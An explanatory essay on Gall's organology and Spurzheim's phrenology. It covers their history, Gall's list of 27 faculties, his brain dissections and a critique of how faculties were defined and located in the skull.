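# Gall's organology and the mistaken division of the mind into faculties

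## Gall, Spurzheim and the doctrine of organs in the brain

Organology was a theory of mind and brain that the German physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) developed in Vienna in the 1790s. Gall held that the mind consists of about two dozen inborn dispositions and talents, among them the drive to reproduce, the desire for property, benevolence and the talent for music, and that each depends on its own part of the brain. He called these dispositions and talents faculties and the parts of the brain organs. He also believed that a strong faculty goes with a large organ and that a large organ shapes the skull above it, so that an observer could judge the organs from the outside of the head, a practice called cranioscopy. His assistant Johann Gaspar Spurzheim (1776–1832) later spread a revised version of the doctrine as phrenology, which became a popular movement and eventually a stock example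 of pseudoscience.

### From Vienna to Paris

Gall studied medicine in Strasbourg and Vienna, took his doctorate in 1785 and built a private practice among well-connected Viennese patients. The historian John van Wyhe (2002), in *The authority of human nature*, traces the inspiration for his system to the philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder, who had argued that the powers in nature can act only through material organs. Around 1792 Gall began to collect the skulls of people and animals with a conspicuous trait, such as cunning or bravery. Vienna's minister of police helped him obtain the skulls of criminals, and by 1802 he owned three hundred human skulls and 120 plaster casts. In 1796 he began to lecture on his doctrine at home, while an assistant dissected brains in front of the audience. He published a first outline of it in December 1798, as a letter to Joseph von Retzer, an official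 of the Austrian censorship.

Spurzheim, a farmer's son from near Trier, first heard Gall's lectures in 1800. According to the 1833 obituary *Death of Dr. Spurzheim*, he became Gall's associate in 1804, after finishing his medical studies, and by then Gall had settled the main principles of the system.

Emperor Franz II had meanwhile banned the lectures. Van Wyhe dates the decree to December 1801, though many accounts, including *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs* (Eling and Finger, 2019), give 1802. The Emperor objected to the excitement the doctrine was causing, to the presence of women in the audience, and to the danger that it would lead to materialism and so undermine religion and morals. Gall denied teaching materialism. He thought of the organs as instruments that the mind needs in this life, and declined to say what the mind is apart from them. The ban mostly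 gave him publicity. Twice as many pamphlets on his system appeared in 1802 as in the year before, and the number doubled again in each of the next two years.

Van Wyhe finds that Gall left Vienna of his own accord in March 1805, partly to see his elderly father, and meant to be away for some months. The story that he was driven out is a persistent legend. He took Spurzheim, a servant, a wax modeller, two monkeys and most of the skulls. The trip grew into a tour of more than fifty cities in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and France. Gall spoke at courts, universities and hotels, inspected prisons and asylums for new cases, and used his listeners' heads as exhibits. He placed the organ of language above the eyes near the root of the nose, and when he came to it at Halle in 1805, the philologist Friedrich August Wolf took off his spectacles and turned his face to all sides for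 the audience.

Gall reached Paris in the autumn of 1807 and stayed for the rest of his life. In 1808 he and Spurzheim submitted a memoir on the anatomy of the brain to the Institut de France, where a committee under the naturalist Georges Cuvier reported that it contained little that was new. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, connect the verdict with Napoleon's warning that French scientists had no need of foreign teachers. Critics had also complained that Gall lectured for money and published no book. His *Anatomie et physiologie du système nerveux* came out in four volumes between 1810 and 1819, with an atlas of a hundred plates. Both men's names are on the first two volumes, but only Gall's is on the others because the two had parted by then. Gall reissued the doctrine in six cheaper volumes, *Sur les fonctions du cerveau*, between 1822 and 1825.

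Gall called his system *Schädellehre* (doctrine of the skull), organology and, later, the physiology of the brain. He disliked the name "phrenology", which the English naturalist Thomas Forster first applied to it in 1815 and Spurzheim then made popular. Spurzheim also changed the system itself. Gall usually gave each faculty several names to show that he knew its function only roughly, but Spurzheim gave each a single name and added organs that Gall did not accept. Much of what later readers know as phrenology is therefore more definite and orderly than what Gall claimed.

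### Five claims

Gall's letter of 1798 sets out seven premises, which later writers have condensed in different ways. Listing five claims together makes it easier to judge what failed.

1. The brain is the organ of the mind, and this includes the passions.
2. The mind consists of many innate faculties that are independent of one another.
3. Each faculty has its own organ in the brain.
4. The size of an organ measures the strength of its faculty.
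5. The outer shape of the skull shows the size of the organs beneath it.

Gall's own account of how he began involves all five. As a schoolboy he noticed that the classmates who were better than him at learning by heart had large, protruding eyes, and he later saw the same thing among medical students. W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, a textbook chapter, reconstructs his reasoning: verbal memory has its own region of the brain, this region lies in the frontal lobes directly behind the eyes, it is unusually large in people who memorise well, and its bulk pushes the eyes forward. Each step could be wrong even if the others were right. For example, a region for verbal memory might exist but be no bigger in good memorisers than in bad ones, or it might be bigger in good memorisers but have no effect on their eyes.

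In Gall's time, few people disputed that the brain was the organ of thought, but its role in the passions was less settled. The French physiologists Cabanis and Bichat still located the passions in the chest and abdomen. The physiologist Pierre Flourens, in *Phrenology Examined*, a polemic that appeared in English in 1846, found nothing new in the claim that the brain is the organ of the mind, but he credited Gall with winning general acceptance for it. Flourens rejected almost everything else in Gall's doctrine.

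Gall's claim about faculties set him against two schools. Followers of Descartes took the mind to be indivisible. Followers of Locke and Condillac derived its contents and powers from sensation and experience, and so had little reason to propose inborn talents. Gall's faculties also differed from the traditional ones. He treated perception, memory and judgment as attributes of every faculty. The faculty of music, for example, includes perceiving, remembering and producing melodies, and a person may have an excellent memory for tunes and a poor one for numbers. Someone could accept this account of the faculties and still hold that the whole brain serves every faculty alike.

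Gall's claim that the brain contains separate organs contradicted the prevailing opinion, which went back to the physiologist Albrecht von Haller, that the brain acts as a whole. Flourens later challenged Gall's view with experiments, though Eling and Finger point out that he had not designed them for that purpose. He cut away slices of the cerebral hemispheres of living animals and reported that intelligence faded as a whole, with no single faculty disappearing before the rest. Yet Flourens also divided the brain by function. He assigned locomotion to the cerebellum, sight to a group of small swellings in the midbrain, breathing to the medulla oblongata (the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord) and intelligence to the hemispheres. The two men therefore agreed that different parts of the brain do different things, but disagreed about what each part does and how finely the brain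 is divided.

The remaining two claims are that an organ's size indicates its power and that the shape of the skull reflects the shape of the brain. Robert M. Young, in *Gall, Franz Joseph* in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, treats them as subsidiary beliefs and as the system's weak point. A small organ might be very active, or a large one sluggish, so size could be a poor measure of power even for an anatomist examining the brain directly. The skull is less direct evidence still. Gall admitted that it does not accurately follow the underside of the brain, and expected that he might have missed organs there.

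The claims are therefore logically independent, except that organs for faculties presuppose faculties of some kind, though not necessarily those on Gall's list. Gall recognized this distinction himself. Eling and Finger report that he was far surer of his principles, such as independent innate functions and their localization in the cortex, than of his final 27 faculties or their locations. Reports of his lectures from around 1800 contain lists of varying length, some including organs in the brainstem that he later dropped. The evidence for the claims is more closely connected, however, because Gall found most of his organs by comparing heads. If organ size or the skull is a bad guide, he loses his main reason for believing in a particular organ, even if such an organ exists.

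### The dissections

Gall was also a serious anatomist. Most of his contemporaries sliced the brain from the top down, which made it very hard to follow the pathways between regions. Gall began at the bottom, where the spinal cord enters the skull, and traced the fibres upwards and outwards.

Flourens, though hostile to Gall, listed what Gall had found in this way. The white matter of the brain is fibrous throughout. Fibres run up from the medulla oblongata through the pons and the large masses of grey matter deep in the brain to the hemispheres, and the bundles thicken at each stage. Some fibres fan out into the hemispheres, while others run inwards and form the commissures, which connect the two sides. In the medulla, fibres cross from one side to the other before they form the pyramids, two ridges on its front surface. Young credits Gall with finally establishing this crossing, which explains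 why damage to one half of the brain can paralyse the opposite half of the body. Gall also held that the white matter conducts and that the grey matter is the source of the nerves.

Some of Gall and Spurzheim's anatomy was wrong, and some of their claims to discovery were disputed. Gall believed that nerve fibres literally grow out of the grey matter, and that the convolutions of the brain are folds which an anatomist can smooth out again. The Edinburgh anatomist John Gordon spent much of a book assessing the two men's claims to discovery. Spurzheim replied in print the same year, and a journal reviewed both works in 1817 under Gordon's title, *Observations on the Structure of the Brain*. A reviewer pointed out in *The Brain and Its Physiology* (1846) that the German physician Johann Christian Reil had published his own dissections in 1807 and 1808 and said he had begun them as early as 1795.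 Even so, Gall's skill at dissection impressed people who rejected his theory of organs. Flourens recalled in 1863 that when he first watched Gall dissect a brain, he felt he had never seen one before.

Gall did not arrive at his organs through this anatomical work. Young points out that Gall had stated his principles in print by 1798, two years before he and Spurzheim undertook detailed dissections, and that the results changed little in the doctrine afterwards. Gall himself said that he had made all his discoveries about function without the anatomy of the brain. In an 1818 passage that Flourens quotes with approval, Spurzheim conceded that one might know the direction, consistency, colour and size of the brain's fibres and still be unable to conclude anything about what they do. For example, the course of a fibre through the pons does not show whether it serves vanity or arithmetic. Cuvier's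 committee had come to a similar view, that the anatomy and the doctrine of organs were compatible but that neither supported the other. The quality of Gall's dissections is therefore independent of his doctrine of organs, which failed.

### Decomposition and localization

Gall was attempting what philosophers of science call decomposition and localization. Petri Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, takes these terms from the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. A system can be decomposed structurally, into its parts, or functionally, into the component operations that together make up what it does. A localization is a hypothesis that a particular part carries out a particular operation.

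The work of a washing machine, for example, divides into letting in water, heating it, turning the drum and draining. Its parts include a valve, a heating element, a motor and a pump. "The pump does the draining" is a localization, and it makes sense only because somebody has already singled out draining as one job among several. Mistakes can occur both in listing the jobs and in assigning them to parts. Someone who says that the heating element does the draining has a sound list of jobs but has assigned one to the wrong part. Someone who opens the machine to look for the part that is gentle with wool has already assumed that gentleness with wool is a single job which some part performs.

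Every localization presupposes a decomposition, even if no one has written it down. Gall's functional decomposition is his list of faculties, and his localizations are the organs. Ylikoski classes these localizations as direct, meaning that Gall assigned each capacity he observed in behaviour to a single component, without first breaking the capacity down into simpler operations.

One diagnosis of organology is that it failed more because of its list of faculties than because of its anatomy. On this view, even a perfect map of the brain would not have made the doctrine work, because Gall was looking for single organs to do things that no single part of the brain does.

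## What Gall and Spurzheim counted as a fundamental faculty

Gall drew up his list of faculties to replace an older one. Medieval writers usually named seven to nine faculties, most often sense perception, intellect, memory and imagination, and some added attention, judgment, language, will or movement. Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, traces these schemes back to Plato's divisions of the soul. Medieval authors placed sensation and imagination in the brain's front cavities, thought in the middle and memory at the back. Anatomists later assigned the same faculties to the brain's solid parts. In 1784 the physiologist Georg Prochaska, who published in Vienna, still listed understanding, will, imagination and memory. He thought that each probably had its own organ in the brain, but admitted that nobody knew where. The idea of separate organs was therefore available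 in Vienna before Gall, but Gall looked for the organs of a different set of faculties.

### Why Gall did not count memory as a faculty

The older faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination, judgment and will, are operations that a mind can perform on almost any subject. A person can perceive an object, remember it, picture it when it is absent, compare it with other things, and decide what to do about it. Gall did not deny that people do all this, but he complained that the terms are "mere abstractions" and explain none of the differences between people or between animals. He asked how sensation in general, or attention, or desire, could account for the love of offspring or for a talent for music, mechanics or poetry.

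He supported the complaint with a comparison from natural history. All bodies have weight and extension, but not all are gold or copper, and a naturalist who studied only general properties like weight and extension would learn nothing about particular substances. Similarly, nearly everyone perceives, remembers and judges, yet people differ in character. The *Manual of Phrenology*, an 1835 translation of a French summary that drew on information from Gall, repeats the argument that qualities common to the whole human race cannot characterise individuals.

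The comparison is weaker than it looks, because all bodies have weight, but gold weighs more than the same volume of copper, and this is one of the oldest ways of telling them apart. Likewise, everyone may have a memory, but some people may have a better one than others, so a general faculty could explain some individual differences by varying in strength. To rule this out, Gall needed his observation that a person who remembers tunes very well may remember places badly.

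A defender of a single memory could reply that people remember best what interests them, what they have practised and what they perceived clearly. Eling and Finger note that Gall pointed to differences that appear in very young children, seem to run in families and last a lifetime. Practice cannot easily explain these differences, but an inborn difference in hearing could. A child who can barely tell one pitch from another takes in little of a melody, however good the child's memory is. Gall's theory and a theory with one memory and several unequal senses therefore both predict uneven memory.

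Gall counted perception, memory, judgment and imagination as modes in which every faculty works. He treated the will separately, as the decision that results when several higher intellectual faculties act together.

Gall did not apply this scheme consistently, because three entries on his final list are the memories of things, of persons and of words. For persons the difficulty is only verbal, since the heading in the fifth volume of his *Organologie* gives "memory of persons" and "sense of persons" as alternatives, and the German term beside them, *Personen-Sinn*, matches the second. Words are a harder case, because Gall has one faculty for the memory of words and another for language, although on his own principle the first should be a mode of the second. He could answer that some people learn verse by heart easily and have no gift for languages. But this would mean that memory for a subject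 can vary independently of talent for it, which fits badly with his account of music.

### Tests for a fundamental faculty

In a passage that Young quotes, Gall asks instead for faculties whose distribution distinguishes the species of animals and whose proportions explain the differences between individuals. He adds that any hypothesis is false if it cannot account for what people observe every day in health and disease. If an illness destroys or intensifies one disposition and spares the others, that disposition has a claim to be a separate faculty.

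Spurzheim set out such tests as a list. He accepted a faculty as primitive if it

- exists in one kind of animal and not in another;
- differs between the sexes of the same species;
- is out of proportion to the other faculties of the same individual;
- appears or disappears at a different time of life from the others;
- can act or rest alone;
- passes from parents to children separately from the others;
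- can stay healthy, or fall ill, by itself.

All seven test whether one disposition can occur without the other, in which case they are not the same faculty. Gall reasoned this way in his discussion of the "carnivorous instinct", from which Eling and Finger quote. He argued that hunger does not explain why animals kill, since weasels and tigers kill when they are not hungry. He also noted that some dogs prefer meat to any other food yet show no wish to kill the birds, mice and hares around them. He therefore counted the urge to kill as a faculty separate from both hunger and a taste for meat.

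This is a reasonable argument that hunger alone does not explain killing, but it does not show that there is a single urge to kill. Gall put a weasel killing hens and a person committing murder under the same faculty, though the two may have nothing in common except that both kill.

The tests also apply only to dispositions that somebody has already named, and they give no rule for when to stop dividing them. Some people remember faces but not names, and others keep time well but sing out of tune. Each such pair could become two faculties. Abilities that are plainly compounds can pass the tests too. Skill in cooking varies between people who are equally good at music and arithmetic, it may run in families, and an illness may take it away. Few people would call it a fundamental faculty, since it draws on taste, planning and manual skill. Gall needed more than independence to tell which of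 his own entries were also compounds.

### The final list

Gall settled on 27 faculties. The table lists them in shortened form, from York University's *The 27 faculties of Franz Joseph Gall*. The right-hand column gives the nearest organ in the revised list that Spurzheim published for English readers in 1815, in *The Physiognomical System of Drs. Gall and Spurzheim*. The pairing is approximate because the two men sometimes drew the boundaries between faculties differently.

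| No. | Gall's faculty | Also in animals | Nearest organ in Spurzheim's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instinct of reproduction | Yes | Amativeness |
| 2 | Love of offspring | Yes | Philoprogenitiveness |
| 3 | Affection, friendship | Yes | Adhesiveness |
| 4 | Self-defence, courage | Yes | Combativeness |
| 5 | Carnivorous instinct, tendency to murder | Yes | Destructiveness |
| 6 | Cunning | Yes | Secretiveness |
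| 7 | Feeling of property, hoarding, theft | Yes | Covetiveness |
| 8 | Pride, love of authority | Yes | Self-love |
| 9 | Vanity, ambition | Yes | Approbation |
| 10 | Circumspection, forethought | Yes | Cautiousness |
| 11 | Memory of things and facts | Yes | Individuality |
| 12 | Sense of places | Yes | Space |
| 13 | Memory or sense of persons | Yes | Form |
| 14 | Memory of words | Yes | Language |
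| 15 | Sense of language | Yes | Language |
| 16 | Sense of colours | Yes | Colour |
| 17 | Sense of sounds, music | Yes | Tune |
| 18 | Sense of numbers | Yes | Number |
| 19 | Sense of mechanics, construction | Yes | Constructiveness |
| 20 | Comparative sagacity | No | Comparison |
| 21 | Sense of metaphysics | No | Causality |
| 22 | Wit, satire | No | Wit |
| 23 | Poetical talent | No | Ideality |
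| 24 | Kindness, compassion, moral sense | No | Benevolence |
| 25 | Imitation, mimicry | No | Imitation |
| 26 | Religion | No | Veneration |
| 27 | Firmness of purpose | No | Firmness |

Gall ordered the faculties from the most primitive to those he thought only humans have. The order follows the old idea of a great chain of being, which ranks all creatures from lowest to highest. Some of his placements are odd. He thought that animals share our faculties for language and arithmetic, but that only humans have a faculty for mimicry, even though parrots and monkeys are well known for it.

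The entries also differ in kind. The full title of the *Organologie* lists the instincts, propensities, sentiments and talents of humans and animals, but Gall did not sort his faculties into these groups. A talent is something a person does well or badly, whereas a propensity is something a person is inclined to do. Gall's account of memory and judgment as modes of every faculty suits talents much better than propensities. For example, a memory for tunes is much easier to describe than a memory belonging to vanity.

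### Vertical and horizontal faculties

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived interest in Gall's classification in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called the older faculties horizontal and Gall's faculties vertical. A horizontal faculty performs the same operation across many subjects, as a general memory would for tunes, faces and places, while a vertical faculty deals with only one subject.

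The distinction is easier to see in a grid whose rows are operations, such as perceiving, remembering and judging, and whose columns are subject matters, such as music, places and persons. Remembering a tune is one cell. Traditional psychologists grouped the cells by row, putting remembering a tune with remembering a face, while Gall grouped them by column, putting it with hearing and composing tunes. If the traditional grouping is right, a person who remembers tunes well should tend to remember faces well, but if Gall's is right, that person should tend to be good at other musical tasks.

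Fodor found four properties in Gall's vertical faculties. They are specific to a domain, genetically determined, associated with distinct neural structures and computationally autonomous, meaning that they do not draw on shared resources such as a common memory or supply of attention. Fodor thought this description fitted the systems that analyse sensory input and language, which he called modules, but not the processes by which people reason and form beliefs. He kept these properties but not Gall's list of faculties. His examples of modules are operations such as analysing colour or recognising a face, rather than traits such as vanity and benevolence.

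Some faculties on Gall's list are also not vertical, meaning limited to one subject matter as music, colour, numbers and places are. Firmness of purpose and circumspection are not limited in this way, since a person can be obstinate or cautious about anything. Comparative sagacity, the ability to see likenesses, looks very much like the general power of comparison that Gall had dismissed as an abstraction when philosophers proposed it. Entry 11 is broader still, since York University's list includes under it the memory of facts and an aptitude for being educated. Gall could defend these entries by saying that people differ in these respects, but people also differ in how good their memory is overall, and he did not accept that as a reason for a general faculty of memory.

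### The lists before Paris

Gall published no list of faculties before 1810, so the earlier versions survive only in other people's accounts. Eling and Finger compared the accounts that appeared between 1802 and 1806. The French émigré Charles de Villers counted 22 faculties in 1802, the Dutch anatomist Gerardus Vrolik counted 30 in 1804, and the minister and historian Martinus Stuart, who heard Gall lecture in Amsterdam in 1806, counted 27. These counts don't reliably show how Gall's own list changed, because Villers had never met Gall, and Vrolik worked largely from a book by a man who had also never met Gall and had relied on Villers.

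The accounts agree better about what the early lists contained. Several begin with an organ of vital force, or tenacity of life, in the medulla oblongata, on the grounds that cutting this part kills an animal at once. Ludwig Bojanus, who attended the lectures in Vienna in 1797 or 1798, also reported an organ of self-preservation, about which Gall was unsure, and an organ for the choice of food in the midbrain. Gall had dropped all three by the time he spoke in Berlin in early 1805.

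Stuart reported in 1806 that Gall now denied ever having accepted a vital force. Gall said that the medulla connects two sides of life, the purely bodily and the conscious, and that cutting a connection is not the same as destroying the organ of a faculty. Eling and Finger think his earlier listeners may have misunderstood him, because he had attacked a metaphysical life force in print in 1791. But several of those listeners independently reported the organ, so he probably did say something like it.

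Tenacity of life would have passed some of Gall's tests. It varies between species, and Gall himself wrote that snails, lobsters and lizards survive the most severe wounds. He seems to have dropped it because he was looking for the organs of "animal functions, moral qualities, and intellectual faculties", not of the functions that keep a body alive. His list therefore rested on a prior decision about what belongs to the mind, as well as on evidence that faculties vary independently.

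Gall included choice of food in the carnivorous instinct, so the same faculty covered what an animal eats and whether it likes to kill. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about dogs that love meat but leave other animals alone. If a dog can love meat without liking to kill, his own reasoning called for two faculties.

### Spurzheim's revision

Spurzheim's 1815 book lists 33 organs for the inner faculties. He merged the memory of words and the sense of language into one organ of language, which removed the anomaly in Gall's list. He also added seven organs: inhabitiveness (attachment to a dwelling place), hope, conscientiousness, size, weight, order and time. Some of these came from splitting Gall's faculties. Gall had included time under numbers, for instance, and the moral sense under kindness.

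Spurzheim's list eventually grew to 35 or 37 faculties, according to *How did Gall Identify his 27 Faculties?* by the blogger Neurocritic (2016). The total is uncertain because Spurzheim listed two organs without a number, one for the appetite for food and one for the love of life. Both closely resemble organs that Gall had given up by 1805. Other followers of Gall reached different totals. The *Manual of Phrenology* has 30 organs, including three that are not among Gall's 27, for the choice of a habitation, philosophical talent and the love of the marvellous. Writers who shared Gall's principles and some of his evidence could thus disagree about how many faculties there were, and they had no agreed way to settle the matter.

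Spurzheim thought the doctrine needed a more scientific arrangement than Gall had given it in his lectures. He separated the feelings from the intellect and divided the feelings into propensities, which are inclinations to act, such as to fight or to conceal, and sentiments, such as caution or hope. Vrolik had already reported three classes of faculties in 1804, with the passions separate from the intellectual faculties, but Spurzheim made the grouping part of the system. His book treats the affections and the modes of the intellectual faculties under separate headings, so he did not have to explain what the memory of a propensity would be.

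English had few single words for the faculties as Spurzheim conceived them, so he coined new ones and cited Locke to justify this. He wanted the names of propensities to end in *-iveness*, where *-ive* stands for the quality of producing something and *-ness* for the abstract state. The names of sentiments were to end in *-ousness*, though only cautiousness and conscientiousness do. For parental love, he rejected "philogenitiveness" because it would mean a love of producing offspring, and chose "philoprogenitiveness", which means a love of the offspring themselves.

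The names were supposed to indicate the faculty and not "any determinate action, whether in its use or its abuse". Murder is an abuse of the fifth faculty, and theft of the seventh. Gall's headings mentioned both, which encouraged people to think that he had found an organ of murder and could pick out murderers by their heads. Spurzheim insisted that the system dealt with dispositions and did not predict individual acts. "Destructiveness" fits that claim better than "tendency to murder", because a person with a strong destructive disposition may become a butcher instead of a murderer.

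The new names were less offensive, but they also made the claims about the organs harder to refute, because they covered a wider range of behaviour. If an organ is said to produce a tendency to murder, a peaceable man with a large one is evidence against the claim. If it is said to produce destructiveness, a defender can look for other outlets, such as hunting or a habit of breaking dishes.

### Property and kindness in the two systems

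In York University's translation, Gall's heading for the seventh faculty combines the feeling of property, the storing of food by animals, covetousness and the tendency to steal. These are different sorts of thing. Storing food is a behaviour, which hamsters and squirrels show without any notion of ownership. A feeling of property involves the thought that something is mine and not yours. Covetousness is a vice, and theft is a crime whose definition varies with the law. Property also appears in the fourth faculty, which the *Manual of Phrenology* describes as the instinct to defend one's person and property. On this scheme, a man acts from one faculty when he saves money and from another when he fights off a robber.

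Spurzheim replaced the whole string with "covetiveness". He admitted that the word was redundant, since "to covet" already means to have a propensity, and said he had added the ending for uniformity. But "to covet" usually means to want what belongs to somebody else, so the name still described an abuse of the faculty, which broke his own rule. He did not mention this more serious problem. He later changed the name to "acquisitiveness", which fits the rule because it applies equally to a merchant, a miser, a stamp collector and a thief, and does not suggest wrongdoing.

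Each new name shifted the boundary of the faculty. Acquisitiveness includes collecting things that nobody else wants, which covetousness does not. But it leaves out the sense of ownership that Gall's heading began with, since a person can be strongly attached to one inherited field and not want a second. Gall assumed that hoarding, owning and stealing have a common cause when he put them under one heading, and Spurzheim kept the assumption when he shortened the heading to one word. None of the new names reflected a discovery of such a cause.

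Spurzheim split Gall's faculty of kindness in two. Gall's heading for it, in York University's translation, includes kindness, benevolence, gentleness, compassion, sensitivity and moral sense. Spurzheim kept "benevolence" as the name of the organ and gave the sense of right and wrong its own organ, conscientiousness, for which he also suggested the name "righteousness". The *Manual of Phrenology* kept one organ, as Gall had, but headed it "Moral Sense".

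Spurzheim had good grounds for treating compassion and conscience as two faculties, since each can occur without the other. A judge may let a guilty man go because she pities him, and a creditor may respect all his debtors' rights but feel nothing for them. But the same test of independence would also divide benevolence. Some people are gentle in manner but unmoved by suffering, while others have a rough manner and give away most of what they earn. Spurzheim probably stopped at benevolence because English has a familiar word for it.

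### Observation, ordinary words and Scottish philosophy

Gall claimed to have taken his faculties from nature. He rejected speculation "in a closet" and, as Young describes, looked for evidence in families, schools, prisons, asylums, medical cases, newspapers and the biographies of famous and notorious people. Young credits him with the first empirical approach to the question of what the faculties are, and calls him the first modern empirical psychologist of character and personality. Young cites Howard Spoerl's article *Faculties versus Traits* (1936), among other works, for this judgment. The description suits much of Gall's list, since pride, cunning, courage and firmness are traits in the ordinary sense, lasting ways in which one person differs from another.

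Observation had some effect on the list. Ordinary language has one word for memory, and the philosophers Gall read treated it as one power. Gall noticed that people remember some kinds of things better than others, so he divided memory into separate faculties. His senses of places and of persons were not simply taken from everyday language. Comparing humans with animals also led him to include dispositions, such as the urge to kill, that a philosopher concerned with human knowledge had no reason to consider.

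Gall's method nevertheless favoured categories that already had names. He says that he paid special attention to everyone who was "distinguished by any quality or faculty". Such people stood out because their neighbours called them misers, wits or mimics, so however carefully Gall examined them, their neighbours had already sorted them. The faculties of satire, poetry and metaphysics also reflect the accomplishments that educated Europeans of his time admired. Someone collecting talents in a society of seafarers might have made navigation a separate faculty.

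Gall most plainly treated a word as evidence in his entry for pride. Its heading includes haughtiness and loftiness, and he attributed some animals' liking for high altitudes to the same organ. In French, *hauteur* means both physical height and arrogance, and the German word for arrogance, *Hochmut*, literally means "high spirit". Apart from this metaphor, pride has no obvious connection with living at high altitudes. Spurzheim evidently saw the difficulty, since he assigned self-love and attachment to a dwelling place to separate organs.

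Another possible source is the Scottish philosophy of Thomas Reid and Dugald Stewart, who described the mind as a large set of original powers. Some of Gall's entries closely match powers discussed in Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), such as parental affection, friendship, love between the sexes, pity and the desires for power and esteem. Gall's heading for kindness also includes "moral sense", a technical term that the philosopher Francis Hutcheson made central to ethics in the 1720s. These parallels do not show that Gall borrowed from the Scots, because both sides could have found parental love and pity in common speech. Much of Gall's list also has no counterpart in Reid, including the senses of colour and of persons, cunning and the urge to kill. Gall also refused to treat Reid's intellectual powers of perception, memory, conception and judgment as fundamental.

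The case is somewhat better for Spurzheim's revision. He was writing for British readers, and he added seven organs. One was conscientiousness, a topic in the moral philosophy those readers knew. Another was hope, one of the three theological virtues of Christianity.

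## How a faculty was assigned to a place in the brain

Spurzheim reports in his 1815 book that Gall first compared the size and shape of whole heads with people's general intelligence, and looked for organs of memory, judgment and imagination. When this failed, he compared whole heads with people's favourite occupations. For some time he believed that great mechanics have faces as wide at the jaw as at the forehead, and that great musicians have triangular foreheads. After several years of work he gave up the idea because he had found exceptions, and he thought that laws of nature have none. He went back to something he had noticed as a schoolboy, that good memorisers had prominent eyes. Here one part of the head seemed to go with one talent, and from then on he looked for prominences on particular parts of the head.

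### The procedure

Spurzheim's account amounts to five steps:

1. Find people in whom a talent or disposition is extreme, preferably from childhood.
2. Feel their heads, or cast them in plaster without the hair, and look for a prominence that they share.
3. Take the part of the brain beneath the prominence to be the organ, and name it after the disposition.
4. Look for the same prominence in other people with the disposition, and for a flat or hollow place in people who lack it.
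5. Compare the result with the heads of animals, of the insane and of different nations.

Gall preferred to study people with one outstanding gift, because he found their organs the easiest to see and thought education had changed them least. He also valued uneducated people, because he thought they were bad at hiding their characters. As physician to Vienna's institution for the deaf and dumb, he could observe its pupils, and he invited coachmen and poor boys to his house and got them to talk about themselves. Plaster busts let him compare people who had never been in the same room. He admitted that he sometimes stared for weeks at the busts of people with the same talent without seeing anything in common, while at other times he noticed an organ almost without thinking about it.

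Gall could also work backwards from an unusual head to an unusual trait in its owner. He found the organ of pride after noticing a raised place at the upper back of a beggar's head and asking the man why he begged. The beggar blamed his pride, saying he had thought himself too important to learn a business. Gall seems to have found the organ of love of offspring in a similar way. Neurocritic reports that he arrived at it during a lecture, when he noticed a likeness between the skulls of monkeys and women.

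Starting from the head is riskier than starting from the disposition, since almost everyone has some striking quality that can explain a bump. If the beggar had blamed laziness or a taste for drink, Gall would have assigned a different faculty to the same place. Spurzheim says that Gall also discovered the organs of circumspection and religion from prominences. But in his own chapters on these organs, Gall describes starting from the disposition, by standing behind two notoriously indecisive people in a public place in Vienna and by visiting churches to look at the heads of those who prayed most fervently.

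Spurzheim treated the remaining kinds of evidence as support. He said that he and Gall had discovered no organ in animals, but had confirmed many by comparing species. For example, he reported that the skulls of rabbits, which dig burrows, differ at the organ of construction from those of hares, which do not. He considered brain injuries "very uncertain" evidence, useful only alongside other proofs. His evidence from nations was little more than prejudice. He cited the anatomist Blumenbach for the claim that the heads of Kalmucks, a people of the Russian steppe, are very broad at the organ of covetousness, and added that people generally admit that Kalmucks are inclined to steal.

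### Property

The chapter on the organ of property opens with stories of more than a dozen people who stole without needing to. Victor Amadeus I of Sardinia pocketed objects of little value wherever he went. An employee of the Austrian government in Pressburg filled two rooms with stolen furniture and never dared use it. The chaplain of a Prussian regiment stole handkerchiefs from the officers on parade and gladly gave them back. A young Kalmuck in Vienna fell ill when his confessor forbade him to steal. The confessor then allowed it on condition that he return everything, and the young man stole the confessor's watch during mass.

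Spurzheim told these stories to show that the urge to steal can be inborn, since it appeared in people who were rich, pious or carefully educated. They are fair evidence that poverty and bad upbringing do not explain every theft. But he does not describe anyone's head in them, so they give no evidence of where an organ is located.

His evidence for the location is one sentence long. He writes that he and Gall examined the heads of "a very great number of thieves" and found one part of the brain much developed in those with a strong propensity to steal, and small in people without it. He puts the organ at the temple, under the front lower corner of the parietal bone, which forms the side and roof of the skull. He does not say how many thieves they examined, how many had a prominence at that spot, or who the other people were.

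Most of these thieves presumably came from the prisons and houses of correction that the two men visited. If so, most of the people whose heads they felt were unlike those in the stories. A prisoner may have stolen because he was hungry or in debt, or because his friends did, and Spurzheim distinguished such thefts from those caused by an inborn urge. To find the organ of the urge, he would have had to separate the compulsive thieves from the rest before he examined their heads.

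After assigning the organ a place, Spurzheim still had to decide what it did. Gall thought that theft was sometimes an excess of cunning. Spurzheim disagreed, because some thieves are not cunning. He also rejected a faculty of possession, since magpies carry off spoons they cannot use and some thieves return what they take. He concluded that the faculty was a propensity to acquire. None of these arguments involves the shape of the head. The same prominence on the same thieves would have suited an organ of cunning, possession, acquiring or even recklessness.

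### Benevolence

For a long time, Gall did not think that goodness of heart belonged in the brain. A family in Vienna often praised the goodness of one of their servants, and told Gall several times that he ought to take a cast of the man's head. Eventually he did, and found a considerable prominence at the top of the forehead, in the middle, which became the place of the organ of goodness. Spurzheim writes that many observations later confirmed this, and that anyone can easily check it in children and adults, but he describes no other human case.

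He relies instead on animals. Roe deer, goats and sheep are gentle by nature, and among dogs, horses and cows some individuals are good-natured while others bite or kick. He reports that the forehead is raised at the corresponding place in gentle animals and hollow there in vicious ones.

The servant's reputation came from his employers. A family may call a servant good because he is kind, but also because he is obedient, patient or honest with money. Gall seems to have taken their word for which of these qualities the man had. The animal evidence is weaker still, because a cow that does not kick may be placid, well trained or slow, and none of these is compassion. Spurzheim explained the difference by saying that the faculty is mostly a passive goodness in animals and becomes much nobler in humans, where it produces mercy, hospitality, generosity and, in sum, Christian charity. He therefore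 assumed that a sheep's mildness and a person's charity come from the same faculty, and used the sheep's forehead to confirm where the faculty lies in people.

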